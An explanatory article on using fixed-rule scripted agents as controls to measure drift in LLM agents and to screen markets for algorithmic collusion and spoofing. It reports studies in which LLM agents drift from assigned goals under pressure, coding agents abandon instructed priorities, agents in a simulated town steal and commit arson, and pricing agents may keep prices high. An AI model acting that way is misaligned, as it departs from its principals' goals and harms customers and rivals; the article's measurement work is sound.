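An LLM agent that behaves well in its first week may behave differently in its tenth. Suppose LLM sellers gradually start to charge more. The environment may have changed, for example through a rise in demand. The sellers' accumulated context (their notes and price records) may be changing their decisions. The company that serves the model may have altered it without telling anyone, which is called a silent update. Or the sellers may have adapted to their partners, for example by learning that a rival always follows a price rise.

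These sources overlap. An agent with fixed weights can adapt to its partners only through its context. Prices can also drift when no agent changes, as when they rose gradually in Lee's all-GPT markets.

### The difference-in-differences estimate

Scripts help to remove the environment's share of a change because their own rules stay the same. The standard calculation is called difference-in-differences:

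drift estimate = (LLM now − LLM then) − (script now − script then).

Suppose the LLM sellers' average profit margin rises from 10 to 16 per cent over six months, while that of scripted sellers with the same costs and demand rises from 10 to 13 per cent. The environment accounts for 3 percentage points of the LLM sellers' rise, so the estimated drift in the agents is (16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3 percentage points. The estimate does not show whether this drift comes from context, a model update or adaptation to partners.

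The calculation assumes that, without drift, the LLM sellers and the scripts would have responded equally to the environment. A cost-plus script, which adds a fixed percentage to its cost, violates this assumption. Suppose demand rose during the six months and an ordinary seller would have raised its margin from 10 to 13 per cent in response. The cost-plus script does not respond to demand, so its margin stays at 10 and the estimate becomes (16 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 6, which wrongly counts the normal 3-point response as drift. Because this script's margin never changes, subtracting its change is no better than having no control. A script that responds too strongly to demand causes the opposite error. If it raised its margin to 16 per cent, the estimate would be zero despite the drift.

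The experimenter can test the assumption beforehand by raising demand in short runs with newly started LLM sellers and with scripts. If both raise their margins by about three points, the script is a reasonable control for changes in demand. It may still be a poor control for changes in cost, which need a separate test.

The starting level matters too. If LLM margins rise from 20 to 26 per cent and scripted margins from 10 to 13, the estimate is again three points, but both margins have grown by 30 per cent. The result is easier to interpret if the scripts start near the LLM sellers' level.

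The scripts should also run in a separate copy of the market, so that the LLM sellers don't affect their results. If two of the scripts' three points came from customers leaving the LLM sellers because of those sellers' higher prices, the environment would explain only one point, and the LLM sellers' true drift would be five points rather than three.

### Monitoring the gap

In a long deployment, the experimenter will want to notice drift early. A control chart can help by tracking a measurement over time and raising an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. Here the measurement could be the daily gap between the LLM sellers' margin and the scripts' margin. The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, tests each day's gap separately and typically raises an alarm when the gap is more than three standard deviations from its normal mean.

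A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formula, which for an upward shift in the gap is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + gapₙ − normal gap − k).

The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, h. The constant k, which is half the shift that the experimenter wants to detect, pulls the sum back towards zero as long as nothing has changed.

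Suppose that the gap normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of three points, and that a rise of three points is worth detecting. Then k, the amount subtracted from each day's gap before adding it to the sum, is half that rise, or 1.5. If the gaps on five successive days are 4, 1, 5, 3 and 6, the sum after each day is 2.5, 2.0, 5.5, 7.0 and 11.5. With a threshold of 10.5, this triggers an alarm on the fifth day. A Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm, because no single gap exceeds its limit of three standard deviations, or nine points.

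A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The table converts Bourazas's thresholds to this example and uses an approximation from the same course for the delays:

| Threshold (points) | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a 3-point rise | Average days to detect a 1.5-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 200 | 7 | 22 |
| 13.2 | 500 | 9 | 31 |
| 15.2 | 1,000 | 10 | 39 |

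Making false alarms five times rarer delays detection by only about three days if the drift is large, but by 17 days if it is half that size. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a typical CUSUM chart with a Shewhart chart. The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations and the Shewhart chart after about 44, even though the CUSUM has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so it makes sense to run both.

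These figures depend on each day's gap being independent of the previous day's, which is unlikely when LLM sellers read their own price history. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between successive days reduces the average time between false alarms from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each gap from earlier ones, using a model fitted to a period without drift, and to chart only the prediction errors.

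Even a well-chosen threshold can perform unevenly across random seeds. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking the fairness of medical risk models, tested CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs with artificially added drift. At the middle threshold, one seed produced all 27 false alarms and another produced seven of the eight missed detections. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold. The experimenter should choose one based on a false-alarm rate fixed in advance and calibrated on data from the population to be monitored.

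### Goal-drift experiments

Most experiments on drift in LLM agents compare the agents with something other than a scripted agent. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had LLM agents manage a simulated share portfolio with one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news stories pushed the agents towards a competing goal, such as maximising profit. In some runs, the agents had to pursue the competing goal for a while before switching back.

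The reference was a run of the same model without pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares in the reference run and 60 per cent in the test run, its drift score was 0.2. Under pressure, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably. In the switching runs, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the other goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64.

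To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the earlier steps with a single token repeated to the same total length. Most of the drift vanished, so context length was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They suggest that agents copy patterns from their context, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

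A script that always repeats its most common earlier action would have been a useful control, because it would show how an agent acting purely from habit scores. A second set of reference runs would also help, because random variation alone produces some apparent drift. The score sets any shift away from the competing goal to zero before averaging, so chance shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the difference between two identical agents' investment shares had a standard deviation of 0.1, their average drift score would be about 0.04.

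*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. The reference was again the same model, this time with a clean history, so the result suggests that accumulated context is a cause of drift.

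However, the newer models inherited a portfolio as well as a history. In some switching runs, they invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, which counts as drift in the score. A scripted trader that buys only suitable shares and never sells would show how much of the score comes from the old shares.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the instruction, and the reference runs used the same agent without those comments. When the instruction favoured efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100 per cent by the ninth task. The tasks were shuffled in every run, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the increase. In another experiment, violations by two of the three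 models rose even without the comments, so reference runs are needed to tell how much of a rise the comments caused. Neither the two 2026 studies nor Arike and colleagues describe a scripted population.

More recent agents seem to keep to their goals well in ordinary work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had coding agents build browser games in runs that typically took several hours and hundreds of model calls or more. A language model compared samples of their work with the current task and with each agent's initial plan, and rated 96 to 100 per cent of the sampled steps as serving the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100 per cent to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the task, often because the scope had grown, with approval, after the agent wrote its plan. Measuring drift against the plan would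 therefore have counted sensible adaptation as drift. This study had no scripted agents either.

Some larger estimates of drift are not based on observed agents. For example, *Agent Drift* (2026) uses a simulation to project a 42 per cent fall in task success.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran much longer experiments with interacting agents. It created five simulated towns, each with ten LLM agents, and ran them for up to 15 days. The agents had to earn energy to survive and could vote on new rules, but they could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The study had no scripted population. Instead, it compared the towns with one another, and compared each model's behaviour in the mixed town with its behaviour in its own town.

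The crime counts in this table come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the experiment. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues:

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Agents alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
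| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call the differences between the last two columns "normative drift" and suggest that agents take on the norms of those around them, which would be adaptation to partners. Grok's rate fell sharply, but the all-Grok town lasted only about four days, so the two rates may cover different stages of town life. Claude's increase consists of three acts by one agent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 0.6, 3.1 and 7.8, a much wider spread than the difference of 1.1 between Gemini's two towns. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad patterns, but they report figures from only one run of each and make no causal claims.

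The experiment provides less evidence of drift over time. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly steady pace, which suggests that the agents' behaviour was fairly constant. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues mention growing restraint as a possible reason, but Emergence AI reports that seven of the ten agents had died by then, which could also explain the levelling off. Counting crimes per living agent would help distinguish the two explanations.

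The agents also received live news and weather. All five towns had the same feeds, so they can still be compared with each other, but the feeds make it harder to compare the first week with the second. A town of scripted agents that stole with a fixed probability whenever their energy ran low would show how crime changes with scarcity alone.

### Frozen models, restarted agents and fixed tests

A script can separate the environment from everything else, but dividing up the rest requires other references:

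| Comparison | Source of change it isolates |
|---|---|
| Script now and script then | Environment |
| Current model and old snapshot, with the same context and market | Model update |
| Long-running agent and restarted agent, with the same model and market | Accumulated context, including adaptation to partners |
| The same test situations on two dates, with an empty context | Change in the model or its servers |
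| The same test situations after time with different partners | Adaptation to partners |

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. To continue the constructed example, suppose that the LLM sellers were new when their margin was 10 per cent. The experimenter now runs four groups in today's market:

| Sellers | Margin |
|---|---|
| Accumulated context, current model | 16% |
| Accumulated context, old snapshot | 15% |
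| Empty context, current model | 14% |
| Empty context, old snapshot | 13% |

Replacing the old snapshot with the current model adds one point, and accumulated context adds two. The last group is the original sellers in a new environment, so their rise from 10 to 13 per cent is the environment's effect on LLM sellers. The scripts' rate rose by the same amount, which supports the assumption that scripts and LLM sellers respond equally to the environment. Real effects will rarely add up this exactly, because a new model may also use its context differently.

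Part of the two points attributed to context may come from the sellers adapting to their partners. To test this, the experimenter can have another group of LLM sellers build up an equally long history with scripted partners, then give both groups the same test situations.

The old snapshot would be a better control than a script, but it isn't always available. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only five of nine model providers documented a way to request a fixed snapshot. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running an openly available model on their own computers or by using a script.

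Fixed test situations can reveal unannounced updates. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. The test is very sensitive and cheap, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It also does not show whether a change affects an agent's conduct, so the experimenter should add situations from the market, such as a rival's price cut.

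The test set should stay the same after a change so that the earlier and later answers can be compared. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this by using one set of prompts for all models. It contrasts its approach with a method that tailors prompts to each service and may need new ones after an update.

### When the interface or the rules change

A script's fixed rules make it useful, but they become a weakness when the market itself changes. Suppose a market starts to accept only prices in steps of 0.05. An LLM seller may read the error message and change its price from 1.47 to 1.45. A script that always charges 1.47 will have every offer rejected, and its profit will fall to zero. The gap between their profits will widen, even though the LLM seller has hardly changed its behaviour.

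A script can also fail without an error message. If the market switches from dollars to cents, an offer of 1.47 remains valid but is a hundredth of the intended price. In Emergence World, the agents could change the rules. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, so a script written on the first day might have broken several of them by the last day even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

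The experimenter should log rejected offers and record the date of every change to the interface or rules. A revised script is a new control and needs its own calibration run and baseline. If possible, the experimenter should run the old and new versions of the market side by side for a while, with LLM sellers and suitable scripts in both. The experimenter can then measure how the new rules affect each group and avoid counting that effect as drift.

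## Using scripted controls in live markets and platforms

In a simulation, an experimenter can restart the market, reuse a random seed and replace any agent with a script. A supervisor of a live market, such as a competition authority or a financial regulator, cannot do any of this, because firms choose their own agents and the same trading day cannot be rerun. A scripted test trader would also deal with real people. For example, a scripted seller that cut its price to see whether LLM sellers retaliate could start a price war and cost innocent firms money.

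Some tests might even be illegal. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) cite the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, which defines spoofing as placing an order while planning to withdraw it before it can trade. If a regulator places a test order only to provoke a reaction and withdraws it before anyone can accept it, the order closely fits this definition. A legal exemption for such tests would not help the traders who acted on the false signal.

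Supervisors therefore need substitutes, and each one gives up something:

| Substitute | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy | Scripts and LLM agents trade in a model of the market | Whatever the model leaves out, such as how real customers and firms would react |
| Non-acting script | A script receives live data and records what it would have done | Feedback, because nobody reacts to its decisions |
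| Non-adopters | Similar firms do not use the technology | Random assignment and a known decision rule |

### Simulated copies

A copy of a market is most faithful when software already does the trading. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with the model Claude about their taste in reading, and had a Claude agent trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. An experimenter could use the same method to replace one agent with a script.

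A stock exchange is much harder to copy. In *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Mahfouz, Balch and colleagues (2021) simulated one with 5,119 scripted traders. Of these, 5,000 placed a single random order a day, and 100 bought below their estimate of the share's value and sold above it. The rest followed common professional strategies, such as market making, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time. To check the simulation's realism, Mahfouz and colleagues compared its statistical patterns with those of real markets. In both, extreme price changes were unusually common from minute to minute and less so over longer periods.

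A simulated market can pass such checks and still mispredict a crisis. The scripts that traded on value took that value from the recorded price of JPMorgan Chase shares, which does not react to events in the simulation. If an LLM trader started a panic in this market, those scripts would keep pulling the price back towards the recorded one, whereas real investors might panic too.

### Spoofing with and without the manipulator

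Simulated markets are well suited to studying manipulation because the experimenter can rerun the same day without the manipulator. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, did this with 28 or 65 rule-based background traders. Some were zero-intelligence traders that ignored the order book, the public list of outstanding orders. Others used recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would be filled, so false orders could mislead them.

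A tenth of the way through each run, a scripted spoofer placed an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, then kept moving the order so that it never traded. Without the spoofer, the buy side of the order book held an average of only about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one, so the false order made demand look much higher than it was.

Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, with the spoofer in only one simulation of each pair. Within a pair, traders arrived at the same times with the same valuations, and the asset's underlying value followed the same path, so any difference came from the false orders. Prices rose after the spoofer arrived in every setting where some traders used the order book. The spoofer had no effect when all the traders ignored the book, which helps confirm that the pairing worked.

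In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) measured the harm in an extended version of the study. In the smaller market, traders who used the order book lost 184 points of surplus on average, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. The loss was about 1 per cent of the best possible total of 18,389.

The spoofer's profit would have been a poor warning sign of spoofing. Wang and Wellman also gave the spoofer a plan to buy cheaply, wait and sell at a higher price, either with or without false orders during the wait. It earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without in the smaller market, and 50.5 with and 46.3 without in the larger one. More than 90 per cent of its profit came from ordinary trading, and the experimenters could measure the rest only by running the same trader without false orders.

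*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) uses a similar control, an "honest" mode that leaves out the manipulative part of the trader's strategy. The background traders were 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 that traded on value, and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

The size of these effects depends on the market's liquidity and on whether the background traders can adapt. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in highly liquid markets, where traders can easily find someone to trade with. When Wang and Wellman let the background traders choose new strategies with the spoofer present, generally fewer of them relied on the order book, but most of the markets could still be manipulated. Tests with fixed scripts measure the harm before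 traders adapt, which may be greater than the lasting harm.

Simulations also give supervisors labelled data for testing a detector, since they know which runs contained a spoofer. In a real market, as Wang and Wellman point out, the intent behind an order is difficult to determine. Honest scripts are as important for these tests as dishonest ones. For example, the market maker that Mahfouz and colleagues wrote cancels all its orders and places new ones every time it acts, so a detector that looks only for frequent cancellations would wrongly flag it as a spoofer.

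### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to plan comparisons of this kind for LLM agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could make markets more volatile under stress if they all respond to similar prompts in the same way (*Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, The Business Times, 2026). In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

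The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare how rule-based and LLM asset managers divide money between investments in a simulated market. Its aims include finding out what makes the managers' decisions correlate, whether stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions change the managers' behaviour. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. In late August, BIS still described the project as ongoing, and its project page had no results.

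The results will depend heavily on the rules the partners choose. Suppose that six of ten LLM managers sell shares on a day when prices fall by 5 per cent. If ten scripted managers all sell after any fall of 5 per cent or more, all ten will sell, and the LLM managers will look fairly independent. If the scripts instead have different thresholds, from 2 to 20 per cent in steps of two, only two will sell, and the LLM managers will seem to be herding. Rules fitted to how real funds traded before LLMs became common would give a more meaningful comparison than either set.

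### Scripts that decide without acting

A non-acting script receives the same live market data as an LLM trader and records the order it would have placed, but never submits it. This method is cheap and harmless, and it uses real data. However, the script's decisions never affect the prices it later receives.

Suppose two LLM sellers both charge the joint-monopoly price of 1.92 in the two-seller pricing game. A non-acting script tracks one of them and always chooses a price 0.05 lower, but never below the competitive price of 1.47. Because the script's price cuts never reach the market, the seller stays at 1.92 and the script records 1.87 in every round. The LLM sellers therefore appear to charge only 0.05 too much. If two copies of the script actually set the prices, they would undercut each other and reach 1.47 in nine rounds, so the LLM sellers are really charging 0.45 too much.

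The script's recorded price correctly shows what the rule would do next in the current market, but not where prices would be if firms followed the rule. The supervisor also can't tell from the record what the script would have earned, because nobody knows how many customers would have bought at 1.87. The supervisor could estimate this from a model of demand, but the comparison would then share the weaknesses of a simulated copy.

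Non-acting scripts work best when one decision has little effect on later ones, as with a small order in a very liquid market or a single sealed bid. They are also useful when the rule depends only on outside information. If the wholesale price of petrol falls by three cents, a script that adds a fixed amount to cost will lower its price by three cents, whether or not that price is posted. An LLM seller that lowers its price by only one cent has departed from that rule, and the supervisor can ask why.

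### German petrol stations

Firms that have not adopted a technology still take part in the live market, so their prices reflect real feedback. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses such firms to study pricing software at German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. AI-driven pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, according to the trade press.

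Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article with the same main title by two of the study's authors, describe four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
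- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each marker, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two markers came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it gets a better manager or when a nearby rival becomes weaker. Either change could raise its margin without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. If headquarters subsidises the software, a station becomes more likely to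 adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

The comparison of local markets says more about competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give these results for areas with exactly two stations:

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin, compared with areas where neither adopted |
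|---|---|
| One | None |
| Both | 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 per cent |

Stations with no competitor in their postcode also had no significant increase in margins. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, these stations and single adopters should have seen increases too. In the two-by-two design, the whole increase would count as interaction. The final version extends the comparison to areas with three stations and again finds higher margins only where all three adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent.

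The pattern is more stable than some of the estimates behind it. The 2021 version used three markers, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average increase of 9 per cent. These differences suggest the average effect depends a good deal on how researchers identify adopters.

### What the petrol study can establish

Some of the inferred adopters may not have used the software. Random misclassification would usually make the estimated effect too small. But a local price war could affect stations' margins and also make them look like adopters, by leading them to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. The instrument would also fail if brands that promoted the software gave their stations a new pricing policy at the same time.

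Clark and Ershov treat the rise in margins as causal but accept that this alone does not prove collusion. As further evidence, they report that in areas where every station adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Part of this result follows from the method, which used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, because that sign covered price changes in both directions.

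In the 2021 version, margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the algorithms, which fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete. But the data ended in December 2018, so stations that adopted in mid-2017 provided only about six months of data after the rise began. Another change in the same areas in 2018 could also have contributed to the rise.

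The non-adopters were not scripted controls either. Assad and colleagues describe them as human price-setters, and some may have used older software with fixed rules. The study therefore estimates the effect of replacing ordinary pricing with the new software, regardless of how either worked, and cannot show how a particular fixed rule would have performed. It also does not show whether rival stations used the same software, which matters because a shared supplier could coordinate their prices.

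### Comparison markets in cartel cases

Courts and competition authorities have long relied on similar comparisons. To estimate how much a cartel overcharged, economists often use the difference-in-differences calculation to compare the cartel's market with a similar one that had no cartel. If petrol margins rise from 8 to 12 cents in the cartel's town and from 8 to 9 cents in a similar town without a cartel, the estimated overcharge is 3 cents.

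Interference can bias this estimate too. If drivers go to the comparison town to avoid the cartel's prices, the cartel will have caused part of the one-cent increase there, and the 3-cent estimate will be too low. Non-adopting petrol stations close to adopters can have the same problem.

Clark and Ershov note that the margin increases in the German study are similar to those that earlier studies attributed to coordination between petrol stations, including a known price-fixing cartel. This similarity makes collusion more plausible. But in a cartel case, investigators often have messages or testimony that establish the agreement, so the comparison market only has to show how much the agreement cost. In Germany, the comparison had to provide most of the evidence that anything was wrong. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

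### Scripted accounts on social platforms

Adding one account to a large social platform changes very little for other users, so researchers can run scripts on the live system, usually to study the platform rather than a learned agent. The script keeps the user's behaviour constant, so differences in what the scripted accounts see must come from the platform and its other users.

Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, created politically neutral bots on Twitter that started by following different news sources. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed, but the first accounts a bot followed had a large effect. Bots that started with conservative sources had interactions skewed to the right and saw more content from unreliable sources, while bots that started with liberal sources saw content closer to the political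 centre. The bots had no political preferences that could explain these differences.

YouTube is a harder case because what people watch depends on both the recommendations and their own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They used more than 150 accounts and could clear an account's history before reusing it. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real person, for half as long, so that YouTube would learn that person's interests.

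One bot then replayed the videos the person had gone on to choose. Other bots with the same history followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, these rule-following bots watched less partisan content than the replay bot, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. For those people, the recommendations seem to have moderated their viewing, while their own choices seem to have made it more partisan.

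A realistic history is important for scripted accounts. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compares real users with automated methods that have no personal history. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos got fewer irrelevant recommendations and more pro-vaccine ones than the automated methods indicated. Scripted accounts must also avoid being detected as bots. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 bots, each with a common American name and its own phone number.

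Even a well-disguised bot cannot show why the platform favours some content. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* tests one explanation by estimating what the bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on views, likes and other measures of engagement. Finding out whether the videos change anyone's opinions requires human viewers, as in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025).

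The same accounts could serve as controls for LLM agents. If LLM accounts on a platform started to post more extreme material, the feeds of scripted accounts with the same starting history would show how much a feed had changed without any LLM's influence.

### False alarms

Most of the markets a supervisor screens will be free of collusion. Suppose that collusion occurs in 20 of 1,000 local markets, and that a test flags 80 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 980. It will correctly flag 16 markets and wrongly flag 49, so collusion occurs in only about 25 per cent of the 65 flagged markets.

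The share depends strongly on how common collusion is, which the supervisor rarely knows:

| Colluding markets per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more collusion. If it lowers the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent and the detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the test will correctly flag 12 of the 20 colluding markets and wrongly flag about 10 others. More than half of the flags are now correct, but the test misses eight colluding markets instead of four. The estimated false-alarm rate may also be too low if it comes from simulated markets of scripts, since real markets have road closures, tax changes and faulty data.

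Running a second test on the 65 flagged markets can help much more if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, both tests will flag about 13 colluding markets and two or three innocent ones, so about 84 per cent of the remaining flags will be correct. But if 30 of the 49 false alarms came from local cost increases that also mislead the second test, both tests would flag about 31 innocent markets, and only about 30 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Two tests that both rely on high prices are therefore much less useful than one test of prices and one of something else.

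### What should follow a flag

The easiest step after a market is flagged is to look for an ordinary cause, such as higher costs, the closure of a competitor or an error in the data. The supervisor can then compare the market with similar ones and check whether prices rose after the firms adopted new software. Independence tests can show whether the firms' prices still move together after accounting for costs and demand.

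If the suspicion remains, the supervisor needs information from inside the firms. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software in petrol retailing, which would show whether competitors use the same program. For LLM agents, investigators should also ask for the instructions, the exact model version, the agents' notes and any messages to rivals. They should do so before the firm changes the model or deletes the records.

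A supervisor with access to the agent can put it in a simulated market, where scripts can act freely. Clark and Ershov suggest running such tests before firms use an algorithm, and flagging any algorithm that punishes rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high. The scripts should raise prices as well as cut them, because some Q-learning sellers lower their own prices in response to either. The supervisor should also run the agent with the firm's actual instructions and a realistic price history, since an agent with an empty context may behave quite differently.

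Even strong evidence that algorithms keep prices high may not establish an offence. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities have focused on communication between competitors, and that adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, discussed whether, if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms involved in prohibited conduct could have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.
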